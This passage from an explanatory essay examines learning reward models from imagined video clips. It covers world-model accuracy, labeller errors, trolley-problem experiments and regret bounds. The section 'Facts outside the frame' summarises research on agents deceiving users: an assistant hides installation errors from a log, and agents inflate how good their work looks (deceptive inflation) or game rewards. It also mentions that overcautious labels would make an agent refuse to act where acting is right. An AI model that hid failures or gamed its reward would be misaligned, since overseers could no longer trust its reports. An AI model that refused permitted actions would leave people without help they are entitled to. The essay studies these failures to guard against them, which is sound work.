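The simulators used to test ReQueST and DROPJ learned from recordings of a single game or arena. Large video models are pretrained on far more visual data, and robotics researchers now use them to test control policies without running a robot. The policy chooses actions, the video model generates what the robot's cameras would show, and a person or another model judges whether the robot succeeded.

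*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) reports the most extensive comparison with reality. A team at Google DeepMind adapted the company's Veo 2 video generator to follow robot movements, then compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot. On familiar tasks, the simulator ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates. It also predicted which changes to a scene would hurt performance most. Toys left on the table mattered least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up most.

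The team also used the simulator to look for danger, which is similar to the purpose of a hypothetical query. They edited hazards into pictures of the workspace and let the policy act in the resulting video. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still inside when told to close the laptop. The real robot did the same when the team rebuilt these scenes with props.

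This is good evidence that a video model can reveal real dangers before anyone gets hurt. But the team checked dangers that the simulator had predicted, which can't reveal the dangers the simulator missed. In both examples, the harm also follows from where the robot moves, and a simulator can show that without predicting how an object slips or breaks. The team reports that contact with small objects remains difficult, and in one clip a new object appeared from nowhere. The simulated episodes lasted only eight seconds.

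Later work found even closer agreement. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) predicted success rates for six policies that correlated at 0.983 with the real rates, and Jeon and Ye (2026) report 0.989 in *RoboWorld*. But a high correlation shows only that predicted success rates rise roughly linearly with real ones, and the predictions can still be inaccurate. If three policies succeed 20%, 50% and 80% of the time and the simulator predicts 5%, 15% and 25%, the correlation is a perfect 1.

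The direction of the error also varies. Veo made the tasks look harder than they were, while both world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made them look easier. When *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) cut generation to two steps to save computation, some of the world models even reversed the real ranking of two policies.

Ranking policies is also easier than producing trustworthy clips for labelling. A success rate averages over many episodes, so errors can cancel out, but a hypothetical query depends on a single clip. Most policies in these tests are competent and behave much like the training data, whereas a search for informative queries visits new states and exploits artefacts in the video. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that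 does either.

### Failing actions drawn as successes

Video models do much worse when tested on what they predict after a bad action. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) took recordings of robots handling objects and changed the actions so that the task should fail, for example by making the robot let go too early or grip too weakly. They then scored 12 configurations of world models on how often the generated video showed the failure. The six that take motor commands as input scored between 13% and 49%. Automated judges gave the scores, and in checks they agreed with human experts more than 85% of the time.

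Larger models were not reliably better. DreamDojo, a robot world model trained largely on videos of people, scored 49% on failures with 2 billion parameters but only 13% with 14 billion. Further training on recordings of successful robot attempts raised the smaller version's completion of ordinary tasks from 14% to 92%, but lowered its score on failures from 49% to 23%. The highest score on failures, 87%, came from a model that takes written instructions and completed only 58% of ordinary tasks. It may therefore have scored well on failures partly because it has trouble depicting success.

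Xu, Hu and colleagues ran each altered action sequence in LIBERO, a simulated set of robot tasks, to check whether it failed, and collected 484 verified failures (*World Models Dream of Success*, 2026). The world model they tested predicts a value for each sequence, where higher means more likely to succeed. It gave 79% of the failures a value above 0.5. Failures averaged 0.601 and successes 0.603, so the predictions hardly depended on whether the actions worked.

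The training data can explain this. Suppose every recorded driver brakes before a certain bend. A world model can then predict from the bend alone that the car will get through safely, and it will fit the recordings as well as a model that takes the braking into account. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that if the data contain only one action for each situation, a predictor that ignores the action can fit them as well as one that uses it. A network trained on such data might still learn the effect of braking from similar bends, but fitting the recordings doesn't require it to.

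The same problem appeared on a real robot arm moving a cup. After the researchers adapted a video model using only successful demonstrations, 27 of its 30 predictions for failing actions ended closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure. This measure probably exaggerates the problem. When three people judged a related model's predictions for 15 failing actions, they saw success in 8, while the automatic measure counted 13.

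Incorrect hypothetical clips are worrying because they can look entirely normal. A video of a gripper lifting a cup breaks no law of physics, so a user has no reason to doubt it, even if the actual commands would have made the gripper drop the cup. Kazantzidis and colleagues' labellers skipped clips that looked impossible, but this does not catch errors that look plausible.

### Ways to repair the simulator

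The most direct remedy is to train the world model on examples of failure. Xu and colleagues retrained theirs on altered action sequences and their verified outcomes. On the robot arm, the retrained model depicted 10 in 30 failing actions as successes, down from 27 in 30. On the LIBERO failures, the share with a value above 0.5 fell to between 30% and 43% across four training runs.

A model can become less optimistic without predicting any better, for example by predicting failure for everything. On another group of LIBERO tasks, the original and retrained models each gave only 2.5% of failures a value above 0.5, but they also gave about 99% of successes a value of 0.5 or less. Where the repair worked best, the model became much better at telling successes from failures, but the share of successes it wrongly marked as failures rose from 31% to 38%.

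The kind of failure mattered too. With 140 failures of each kind, altered versions of successful demonstrations produced a gap of 0.124 between the average values for successes and failures, while failures from the robot's own policy produced a gap of only 0.014. This is possibly because an altered demonstration shares its opening with a success, so the training data includes two different actions that lead to different results from the same point. But this repair requires somebody to carry out the failing actions, which does little harm when a robot drops a cup but would mean driving cars over the edge on the mountain road.

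A conventional physics simulator can supply the accidents instead. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Happy Path*, simulated about 62,000 attempts to grasp objects, many of them slightly misplaced or mistimed. They first tested how accurately five existing world models predicted the object's movement. The best model's error was only 10.4% lower than that of a method that repeats the first frame, and two models did worse than that method.

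Training on the simulated attempts reduced one model's error by 28%. The model improved less on clips related to failure (21%) than on the others (37%). Another model, DreamDojo, got worse at predicting the object's movement. The retrained models reconstructed real videos of failed grasps slightly better, which suggests that some of the learning carries over from simulation. But this approach requires a physics simulator that already represents the hazard correctly, and for many hazards nobody has one.

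*RENEW*, the method behind the maze example, corrects the world model using a person's judgments of which of two imagined clips is more realistic. This repair stage needs no real accidents or physics simulator. The training formula is again Bradley–Terry, but the log-probability of each clip under the world model replaces its total reward. Suppose each clip is a single step, and the world model gives probability 0.6 to passing through a wall and 0.2 to stopping at it. The formula then predicts that a person will choose the realistic clip, in which the wall stops movement, with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 25%. When the person does choose it, training raises the probability of stopping relative to that of passing through.

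Asking about realism avoids rewarding the shortcut through the wall, but each answer carries little information. A comparison shows only which of two predictions is better, while a recorded transition gives the full next state. Learning simple puzzle games from scratch took around a million comparisons to match or beat the accuracy obtained from 1,000 real transitions. At three seconds each, those comparisons would take more than 800 hours.

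*RENEW* therefore starts from a world model that is already mostly right and collects labels on the situations where an ensemble's predictions differ most. In mazes of four sizes, 1,600 of these labels raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 84–88% to 94–97%, compared with 90–93% for the same number of labels on randomly chosen situations. In the 10-by-10 maze, accuracy rose from 87.6% to 97.2%. If a ten-step plan's transitions were drawn at random, this would raise its chance of containing no error from 27% to 75%.

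Targeting also protected what the world model had already learned. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, labels on random situations made the model worse, while targeted labels improved it. But in two simple tasks with continuous movement, random situations worked better when each query compared two candidates, apparently because the ensemble's disagreement predicted its errors less accurately there.

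In these experiments, a program with access to the true next state answered every question in place of people. *RENEW* argues that people would do well because they easily notice when an object vanishes or passes through a wall. This is plausible for such errors, but it would be much harder to see that a car is going slightly too fast to hold an icy bend. Both clips in each pair come from the world model, so if it never generates a slide, the user can only choose between two clips in which the tyres grip. If all the models in the ensemble predict grip, the method is also unlikely to select the bend for a question.

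## When the user's label is wrong

From here on, we assume that every clip shows exactly what would happen. The user could still give a mountain road clip a bad label in three ways.

The user may be unable to tell what the clip shows. For example, the car is driving through fog at night, and a dark patch ahead could be wet tarmac or the start of the drop. The user then picks "neutral" or "unsafe" more or less at random.

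The user may see what is happening but have no settled view of it. For example, a car's brakes fail, and it can either hit a rock wall and injure its owner or roll into a parked van that may have someone asleep inside. Few people have decided in advance which outcome they would want. The user makes up an answer on the spot, and might have given a different one after watching a different clip.

The user may also lack a fact that the clip doesn't show. For example, a car comes down a mountain pass at a steady speed with its brakes on all the way, and the brakes are about to fail from overheating. The user confidently labels the clip good and would give the same label if asked again.

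These labels look the same in the training set, but they should respond differently to further questions:

| Problem | Is there a right label? | Same clip shown again | Clip shown to someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable clip | Yes, but the clip doesn't reveal it | The answer often changes | Often a different answer |
| No settled view | Perhaps not yet | The answer may change with the wording or order | Possibly a sincere disagreement |
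| Missing fact | Yes, and the user would give it if told | The same wrong answer | Usually the same wrong answer |

### Queries that people couldn't read

Researchers ran into unreadable queries long before anyone trained a reward model on imagined behaviour. Around 1990, Eric Baum devised a method for training neural networks that generates its own inputs and requests a class label for each, which is called a membership query. Baum proved that these queries allow certain small networks to be learned efficiently, which can be intractable from ready-made examples alone. In *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, Baum and Lang reported that the method also learned far more complicated functions in tests. A computer can answer any membership query about a mathematical function exactly.

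In 1992, Kevin Lang and Baum tried the method on handwritten digits, with people answering the questions. The attempt failed, as Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) recount in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*. The algorithm typically generated something like a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7 for people to label, and their answers were very inconsistent.

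An efficient program ends up requesting labels for ambiguous shapes, as a simplified search shows. Suppose the program can morph a 5 into a 7 along a scale from 0 to 1, and people would ideally put the boundary at 0.6. The user labels the shape at 0.5 a "5" and the shape at 0.75 a "7", so the boundary must lie between them. Each label halves the remaining range, and ten labels locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the scale. But after the first few labels, every shape is close to the boundary, where people are least able to tell a 5 from a 7.

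A single wrong answer can also ruin this search. If someone calls the shape at 0.5 a "7", the program discards everything above 0.5. Even if all later answers are correct, the program will put the boundary at 0.5.

ReQueST's search for uncertainty also leads it to ask users about boundaries. The edge of the road in the racing game made a good question because anyone can see where tarmac meets grass. Labels are less reliable when the user's own boundary is vague. ReQueST's penalty on improbable clips can keep out shapes that resemble nothing in the data, but it gives no grounds for excluding fog if the recordings include foggy nights.

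Some researchers responded by doubting the whole approach. Freund, Seung and colleagues noted that in most work on queries, the learner constructed its own questions. They thought it was unclear how far the successes generalised, because each applied to a particular class of problem. If a program only picks among real examples, the user never has to label something that doesn't exist. But this restriction would rule out hypothetical clips of accidents that nobody has recorded.

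Angluin and colleagues studied how much a program can still learn when some of the answers are bad. They compared a labeller that sometimes answers "I don't know" but is otherwise always right with one that sometimes gives a wrong answer. They assumed that the bad answers fall on the questions where they most hinder learning, and that repeating a question gets the same answer.

Anything a program can learn efficiently from the labeller who makes mistakes, it can also learn efficiently from the one who admits ignorance, given some extra help described below. Angluin and colleagues left open whether the reverse is true, but they found a class of problems where the number of questions needed grows far faster with wrong answers than with "I don't know".

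The published version of ReQueST has no such option, so a confused user will probably choose "neutral". The reward model then learns that the view is harmless, as with the blurred clips that Rahtz and colleagues' contractors scored 0.

An "I don't know" button has limits for a car. In one version of Angluin and colleagues' theory, the finished program may classify the unanswered cases in any way, because if nobody can say whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, it doesn't matter what the program calls it. That is reasonable for blurs nobody will ever write, but the car will have to drive through fog, where it matters whether the program correctly identifies a dark patch as the drop, even if the user couldn't.

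The additional help in their theory is also hard to get. The program can submit its entire current hypothesis and, if the hypothesis is wrong, receive a correct counterexample. For a reward model, someone would have to inspect the whole model and reliably point to a mistake. The closest thing in ReQueST is the search for clips with the highest and lowest predicted reward, but the same user labels those clips, with the same limitations.

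Asking the same question again helps only if the errors are independent. If each answer has a 30% chance of being wrong, the majority of 3 independent answers is wrong about 22% of the time, and the majority of 11 about 8%. If the user gives the same wrong answer every time, the error rate stays at 30% however often the program asks. Angluin and colleagues point out that the program can then only use groups of related questions, whose correct answers must be consistent with each other.

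### Answers made up on the spot

Reddy and colleagues motivate ReQueST with the trolley problem, which is easy to understand. The user's answer is meant to show whether they are a consequentialist, who wants the fewest people harmed, or a deontologist, who objects to actively harming someone regardless of the total number harmed.

This works if the user already has an objective that covers the case. But many people haven't decided between the two views and may have to invent an answer. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people can find it hard to understand their own objectives through introspection. The reward model will still be trained on an invented answer as if it reflected a value system, and will generalize from it to other situations.

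Psychologists, notably Paul Slovic, call such an answer a constructed preference, because the person forms the preference in response to the question. For example, many people choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one, so the order of their preferences depends on how someone asks. If people do the same with imagined driving, a reward model trained on a person's comparisons could rank two clips in the opposite order from one trained on the same person's scores, even if neither the user nor the program made a mistake.

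Some AI safety researchers say that people, like neural networks, are subject to distribution shift. A network trained on dry roads may give arbitrary answers about snow, and human moral intuitions, which also come from a limited range of situations, may be unreliable outside it. Suppose a computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem to be conscious. Is it acceptable to switch the game off? Does it matter if the player saves it first, never intends to resume it, or knows that an identical copy is running elsewhere? Most people have an immediate feeling about the first question, but few would trust their feelings about all of them.

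One fair objection is that gut feelings should stop people when a clever theory leads somewhere terrible, such as killing a whole class of people to bring about a golden age. But gut feelings are less help to someone who has to label thousands of unfamiliar clips, most of which don't trigger any strong feeling. If that person labelled everything strange as unsafe, the finished agent would refuse to act in cases where acting is right.

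### When people face the real choice

Experiments that put people in a real dilemma give some idea of how far we can trust answers about imagined cases. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, brought 192 students one at a time into a laboratory with two cages wired to an electroshock machine. One cage held five mice and the other held one. An experimenter told each student that the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students only learned this afterwards. Another 83 students read a description of the scene and said whether they would press the button.

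Of those who only imagined the choice, 34% declined to redirect the shock, compared with 16% of those who made it in the laboratory (p = 0.017). The two groups came from the same pool of students but were different people, so the experiment doesn't show how many individuals would have changed their minds.

Both groups had also rated ten written dilemmas for how appropriate it was to sacrifice one person to save several. These ratings predicted the answers to the imagined mouse dilemma (p = 0.03) but not the decisions in the laboratory (p = 0.41). But students in the laboratory who had rated sacrifice as more appropriate felt less doubt and discomfort about their decision, and when they pressed the button, they did so sooner.

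The second finding is weaker than it looks. Other researchers found that the ratings did not predict imagined choices significantly better than real ones. In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) agree that the study had too few people to settle this. Some students may also have seen through the deception. On average, the students were 55% certain that no shock would come, although leaving out the 12 who were completely certain didn't change the results.

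A similar experiment found a gap in the opposite direction. Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) describe it in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, a commentary on the mouse study. Participants could click a switch to save the meals of five children in a Ugandan orphanage, but another child there would then lose a meal.

| Experiment | Said they would intervene | Intervened when it was real |
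|---|---|---|
| Electric shocks to mice, students in Belgium | 66% | 84% |
| Meals for children, British participants | 91% | 80% |
| Meals for children, Chinese participants | 73% | 49% |

A program cannot correct imagined answers by assuming they are always too cautious by the same amount, because the results differ in direction. Bostyn and Roets suggest that the type of harm explains part of this difference. The children were thousands of miles away and were losing part of a gift the experiment had provided, while the mice were in the room and faced pain.

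Colman and colleagues cite research in which people said they would give up more money to spare someone a mild electric shock than they actually gave up when the shocks were real. Economists call this difference between stated and actual payments hypothetical bias. One explanation is that calm people fail to appreciate how strong feelings will affect their choices. A user who labels near misses is calm too, and so may make the same mistake.

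Bostyn's group later ran experiments with people as the victims and found a clearer link between imagined and real choices. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports two studies with 794 participants in total, who had to decide whether two volunteers would receive real, painful shocks or a third would receive one instead. Participants' answers to traditional dilemmas "moderately" predicted their decisions, although Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*.

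Each participant then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mainly to spread the pain more evenly. Some said they wanted to do the opposite of what they had done before. This is a further problem for labels on short clips, because a reward model that scores single frames or steps can't represent that one person has already been shocked, and a user who sees the clip without its history can't take that into account.

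### Judging an agent is a different task

These participants were predicting or carrying out their own acts, sometimes under pressure and with the victims in front of them, whereas a user labelling a clip is deciding what a machine should do. Someone who knows they would freeze in fear at the wheel can consistently want the car to swerve, and in that case their calm answer is a better guide to what the car should do than their own behaviour would be.

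The percentages above therefore aren't error rates for labels. Colman and colleagues similarly argue that the mouse study compared predicted behaviour with real behaviour but revealed little about moral judgment, because nobody in the laboratory was asked which choice was morally right. They also cite an earlier experiment with the orphanage meals, in which people's judgments about what was permissible differed between two versions of the dilemma but their actions did not differ significantly.

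However, judgments can also change when a case becomes real. In another experiment that Colman and colleagues describe, the victims were quiz participants who could lose their winnings. People who read about the situation judged it differently from people who saw it happen. Judging a situation is closer to what a labeller does than pressing a button is. Watching a simulated clip falls between reading about an event and seeing it, and these experiments don't show which it resembles more.

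The evidence therefore gives good reason to expect that labels on unfamiliar moral cases will depend on how the cases are presented, but not to expect any particular error rate. For most driving clips, the user is judging whether the car stays on the road, so there is no moral dilemma and the problem hardly arises.

### Facts outside the frame

A user who sees accurately and has firm values can still be misled if they see only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what an agent learns when people judge its behaviour from partial observations. In the paper's main example, an AI assistant installs two pieces of software and the user sees only a log. If the second installation fails, the log normally shows an error, but the assistant can add a command that hides it. If the log has no message about the second installation, the assistant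 may have hidden a failure or never tried to install the software.

As an invented example, suppose a user values a visible failure at −4, a hidden failure at −5, and not trying at 0. When the log is silent, the user thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that nothing was tried. The expected value of a silent log is therefore 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 0 = −1, which is better than −4. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the user will prefer the hidden failure to the visible one 95% of the time. With full information, they would prefer it only 27% of the time.

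The user's preference is sensible given the log and their beliefs, and it would change only if they were at least 80% sure that a log with no errors means a hidden failure. But the reward model will learn from it that hiding errors is good. More labels from the same user, or from a language model that reads the same log with the same expectations, will only increase the reward model's confidence in this.

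Lang and colleagues explain what goes wrong in general by distinguishing a trajectory's true worth, G, from G_obs, the worth it appears to have on average to someone who sees only the observations. When each state always produces the same observation, ordinary preference learning with unlimited data recovers G_obs, up to a constant. An agent trained on the result will therefore maximise how good its behaviour looks to that person.

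To describe the resulting behaviour, they split the user's error into two parts. The overestimation error E⁺ is the amount by which a trajectory looks better than it is, and the underestimation error E⁻ is the amount by which it looks worse. At most one of them is above zero for any trajectory, and

G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻.

A policy that looks best but isn't has a higher average G_obs and a lower average G than a policy that is best but doesn't look it, so its average G_obs − G is larger. By the equation, its average overestimation must be higher, its average underestimation must be lower, or both. Lang and colleagues call the higher overestimation deceptive inflation, since the agent gains by making the user overrate it. They call the lower underestimation overjustification, because the agent gives up real value to correct the user's unfairly low impression.

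Hiding the error message is deceptive inflation. An example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends an hour with an adviser going through last week's work. The adviser is better informed, but the hour is wasted because it leaves no time to discuss what to do next. A car trained by a nervous user might similarly stop before each bend to show the user an empty road on its camera.

Lang and colleagues analyse labels on behaviour that happened, but their argument applies whenever what the user sees differs from what happens. A front-facing camera leaves out the same things in a simulated clip as in a real one, so the descent with overheated brakes will look good in both.

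Hypothetical queries even remove one chance to discover the mistake. After enough real descents, the brakes fail and the user finds out, but a short imagined clip may end before that happens. ReQueST also searches for behaviour with high predicted reward, which should expose reward hacking. That search may well return the same smooth descent, and the user will label it good again.

### Knowing what the user can't see

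A program that is given the user's beliefs after each observation could try to allow for the user's limited view by looking for a reward that explains the answers given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated user in four versions of their software examples. The method that modelled the user's beliefs found the best policy in three of them, while ordinary preference learning found it in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicts that the answers leave the reward partly undetermined.

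The underlying problem is that different rewards can lead to identical answers. Suppose a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the assistant used the command that hides errors, and the user thinks the two cases are equally likely. If the user's answers show that such a log is worth 4 on average, the installations with and without the command could be worth 4 and 4, 8 and 0, or 0 and 8. All three pairs fit every answer the user could give about the log. A program that assigns 8 to the installation with the command will teach the assistant to use the command, even with a perfect model of the user.

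Sometimes other observations rule out the wrong rewards. In Lang and colleagues' second example, where the assistant can write a longer log, the answers determine the worth of every trajectory up to a constant. Lang and colleagues also prove that, in cases like this, a small mistake about the user's beliefs causes only a small mistake in the reward. But the program still needs a description of those beliefs, and people don't form beliefs about every detail of a complicated environment. Lang and colleagues suggest that it may be more practical to model what people expect about the features that matter to them.

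### Why searching for strange clips makes it worse

All these mistakes are probably more common on strange clips than on ordinary ones, and a program that looks for informative queries collects more strange clips. Suppose that a user mislabels 2% of ordinary clips and 30% of strange ones. These rates are only illustrative, but they show how much the mix matters. Here are two sets of 1,000 labels from that user:

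| | 5% strange clips | 80% strange clips |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels on ordinary clips | 19 | 4 |
| Wrong labels on strange clips | 15 | 240 |
| Total wrong | 34 (3.4%) | 244 (24.4%) |

The user is equally reliable in both cases, but the second set contains seven times as many mistakes. A test on ordinary clips wouldn't reveal the problem, because the user would label 98% of them correctly. Yet the errors Kazantzidis and colleagues planted showed how much damage wrong answers about danger can do.

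Whether the second set is worse for learning depends on the type of mistake. The second set also contains 560 correct labels on strange clips, compared with 35 in the first. If the errors are random, the larger number of labels can more than make up for them. For example, if 21 labels on closely similar clips each have an independent 30% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only about 3% of the time. A reward model that fits all the labels could then learn the right answer.

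Suppose instead that the 30% comes from a user who is always wrong about three kinds of strange clip in ten and always right about the other seven. If steep descents with overheated brakes are one of the three, 21 labels on them give the model 21 pieces of evidence that they are safe, and more labels won't correct the error. Asking about strange clips may still be worthwhile because the user labels the other seven kinds correctly, but the reward model doesn't show which three are wrong.

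If a user makes up answers depending on mood, they will partly average out, although the user might not endorse the average after thinking about it. If the user remembers an earlier made-up answer and sticks to it for consistency, that one answer can turn into a firm rule.

### How a wrong label can end the search

Disagreement between the networks in an ensemble should show when the reward model is uncertain, but a single confident mistake by the user can remove that disagreement, because ReQueST fits every network to the same labels. In the earlier example, two networks disagreed about a car on wet gravel, with an uncertainty score of 0.37. Suppose the gravel is dangerous, but the user can't see how loose it is and labels the clip safe. Training on that label can make both networks predict that the gravel is safe, which lowers the uncertainty score even though the prediction is wrong.

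After training on this label, the networks might give the gravel a 95% and a 93% chance of being safe, which would bring the uncertainty score below 0.001. A correct label would have moved both networks the other way and lowered the score just as much. Because of the wrong label, the planner treats loose gravel as safe, and any safeguard that relies on disagreement between the networks will miss the error.

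Random labelling errors show up in the networks' average prediction. If users label similar foggy clips unsafe half the time, the networks will tend to agree on a probability near 50%, which shows that the case is doubtful even though the networks no longer disagree. If every user makes the same mistake, the networks also agree, but their predictions look just as they would if the labels were correct.

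The other searches don't reliably lead back to the mistake. The search for novelty moves away from clips like those already labelled. The search for high predicted reward may revisit the gravel if the user called it good, but the same person will then see the same misleading view. If the label was "neutral", the clip's predicted reward is neither high nor low, so the searches for high and low predicted reward are unlikely to return to it. More rounds of questions will then improve the model elsewhere and leave this mistake in place.

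## The argument that such a reward model can be trusted

Anyone who lets a car drive by a reward model learned from imagined clips is relying on five claims:

1. The queries cover the situations that the finished agent will reach.
2. The imagined clips show what would really happen.
3. The labels express what the user wants.
4. The reward model fits the labels and generalises correctly to cases that nobody labelled.
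5. If the reward model makes only small errors on the queries, the agent loses little by following it.

If all five are true, the car will drive almost as well as if it knew the user's wishes. But world models often show failing actions as successes, especially when trained only on successes. And when a clip leaves out a fact users need, they can give it the same wrong label every time. The other three are coverage, generalisation and the step from small errors to small losses. That last step is a mathematical question, and answering it also shows what coverage and generalisation must achieve.

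### From small errors to small losses

Regret is the true reward an agent loses because it optimised the learned reward in place of the true one. Write V(π) for the true reward that policy π earns on average in one episode, and V̂(π) for the total that the reward model predicts. Let π* be the best policy according to the true reward, and π̂ the best according to the reward model, which is the one the agent follows. Then

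regret = V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The middle bracket is never above zero because no policy has a higher predicted total than π̂. The regret is therefore at most the amount by which the reward model underestimates the best policy's total plus the amount by which it overestimates the total of the policy the agent follows.

Suppose the reward model is wrong by ε points per state on average over the queries. The agent won't visit states in the same proportions as the queries. Let C be the largest ratio, over all states and both policies, between how often a policy visits a state and how often the queries include it. If C is 5, no state is more than five times as common in the agent's driving as in the queries, so the average error per step of driving is at most 5ε. Over an episode of H steps, each of the two errors is at most HCε, which gives

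regret ≤ 2HCε.

With 100 steps, an average error of 0.01 and C = 5, the agent loses at most 10 points per episode. Researchers who study learning from fixed datasets call C the concentrability coefficient, and *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) defines it for a single policy as this ratio.

The derivation assumes that the agent finds the policy with the highest predicted reward. A car that plans with a faulty world model may not find it, and then the middle bracket can be positive.

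### One trap among 10,000 states

The bound is correct, but it can allow a disaster even when the average error is tiny. Suppose the agent makes a single decision, choosing one of 10,000 places to go, and the queries cover each place equally often. The best place is worth +1. The reward model scores every place correctly except a trap worth −10, which it scores at +10.

The error at the trap is 20 points, so the average error over the queries is 20/10,000 = 0.002. The agent always goes straight to the trap, but only one query in 10,000 was about it, so C is 10,000. The bound on regret is 2 × 1 × 10,000 × 0.002 = 40, and the actual regret is 1 − (−10) = 11.

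The three brackets add up to 0 − 9 + 20 = 11. The model rates the best honest option correctly, so the first is 0. It rates the trap 9 points above that option, so the second is −9. It overrates the trap by 20, which is the third. The bound is 40 because it counts the second bracket as 0 and allows for a 20-point error on the honest option too.

The trap doesn't need such a high score. At +1.1 it would still beat every honest option, and the agent would lose the same 11 points with an average error of only 0.0011. With a million places instead of 10,000, a single trap scored at +10 would produce an average error of only 0.00002, and the regret would still be 11.

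No level of average error is therefore low enough to be safe for every possible set of queries, though there is a safe level for any one particular set. With 10,000 equally queried places, an average error below 0.00005 keeps the regret below 1, because the errors at all the places then add up to less than half a point. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error there are realistic data distributions that allow high regret. They find similar problems when training penalises the agent for straying from a reference policy, as is common with language models.

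*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) is an older parallel. It studies agents that observe a reward, possibly a false one, in each state they visit. The setting is deliberately easy. Rewards run from 0 to 1, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and at least half the risky states have a true reward of at least 0.5. Yet with false rewards in as few as two of n risky states, the average loss per step can be as high as 1 − 1/n, which for 10,000 states is 0.9999 out of a possible 1. In the worst case, an agent that knows some rewards may be false does just as badly, because it can't find out which ones.

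One response is to limit the largest error instead of the average. For one-step decisions, *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) uses the largest error among the candidate actions to bound the loss of an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action. The largest error in the example is 20, which is alarming, but nobody can measure it without finding the trap.

Average error can also overstate the harm done by a reward model's mistakes. A reward model that adds 5 points to every place's score has an average error of 5 but causes no regret, because only the differences between scores affect the choice. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some errors even help agents trained by policy gradient, a family of methods that gradually adjust a policy towards higher reward.

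### The part of the error that developers can measure

In the bound, ε is the distance between the reward model's scores and the true reward. Developers can only measure the distance between the scores and the labels. The true error can be as large as the two distances added together:

|score − true reward| ≤ |score − label| + |label − true reward|.

The reward model could have given the trap a score of +10 for several reasons. The user may have labelled the trap correctly, but the network failed to fit one surprising label among 10,000. The world model may have generated a clip that showed the trap as a pleasant lay-by. Or the user may have seen the trap clearly and misjudged it. In the last two cases, the reward model can match every label exactly, so the measured error is 0 even though the regret is still 11.

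If the network failed to fit the label, developers could catch the error by listing the labels it fit worst. They would have to look at individual cases, because one bad fit would barely change the average error over 10,000 labels. They would also have to decide whether the label or the network was wrong. Christiano and colleagues' guard against careless answers also limits how much one correct but surprising answer can change the model.

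Generalisation matters more for a car, whose camera never records the same image twice. Every state it meets lies between labelled ones, so the state's score depends on how the network interpolates. Theorems usually handle this with assumptions. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the learner can represent the true reward, that people's answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and that training finds the best fit. The linear model in EARS could not represent the traffic reward, which violates the first assumption.

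Under their assumptions, Pace and colleagues prove a bound for an agent that learns a world model from recordings and a reward from comparisons between recorded trajectories. Leaving out constants and slowly changing factors, it has the form

regret ≤ A × C_T/√N_o + B × C_R/√N_p.

N_o is the number of recorded steps and N_p the number of comparisons. C_T and C_R measure how well the recordings and the comparisons cover the best policy. Four times as many comparisons halve the part of the bound that comes from the reward model but don't change the part that comes from the world model, so past a certain point more comparisons hardly reduce the bound.

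The factor B contains a number, κ, that can become enormous when comparisons can be very one-sided. If a careful drive and a fall off a cliff differ by 10 points, people will choose the careful drive almost every time, just as they would if the difference were 15. We can therefore learn little from their answers about how much worse the fall is. With the Bradley–Terry formula, κ is about 5 if trajectories can differ by at most 1 point, and about 22,000 if they can differ by 10. The guarantee is weakest for the extreme cases that hypothetical queries are meant to cover. This affects the size of the penalty more than its direction, but the size matters when a planner weighs a small risk of falling against a faster delivery.

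Errors in a world model can also get into the reward when people judge only real behaviour. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), people compare real trajectories, but the learner has to use an inexact model to work out what state the agent was in. The model's error then adds a term to the error of the learned reward, alongside the usual error from having too few labels.

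All these bounds describe the worst case, and results in practice could be much better. But the little evidence available doesn't support relying on measured error, which was a poor predictor of how well Rahtz and colleagues' agent would perform.

### Coverage that recordings cannot provide

The strongest argument for imagined queries is that C can be infinite when all the queries come from recorded clips. If the drop was always on the left in the recorded driving, no clip shows a drop on the right. For a policy that will meet one, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

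More recordings of the same road won't help. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a result by Rashidinejad and colleagues about learning a policy from fixed data. If C is finite for the best policy, enough data will yield a policy arbitrarily close to it, and the amount needed grows in proportion to C. If C is infinite, no algorithm is guaranteed to do better than the policy that produced the data.

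*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with access to a generative model, a simulator that can be queried for the outcome of any action in any state. An agent with such a simulator can choose which states and actions to cover, rather than being limited to those in a fixed dataset. A world model is an imperfect version of that simulator. If even one imagined query in a thousand is about drops on the right, the ratio there falls from infinity to at most 1,000. ReQueST learned about the trap in the navigation task this way.

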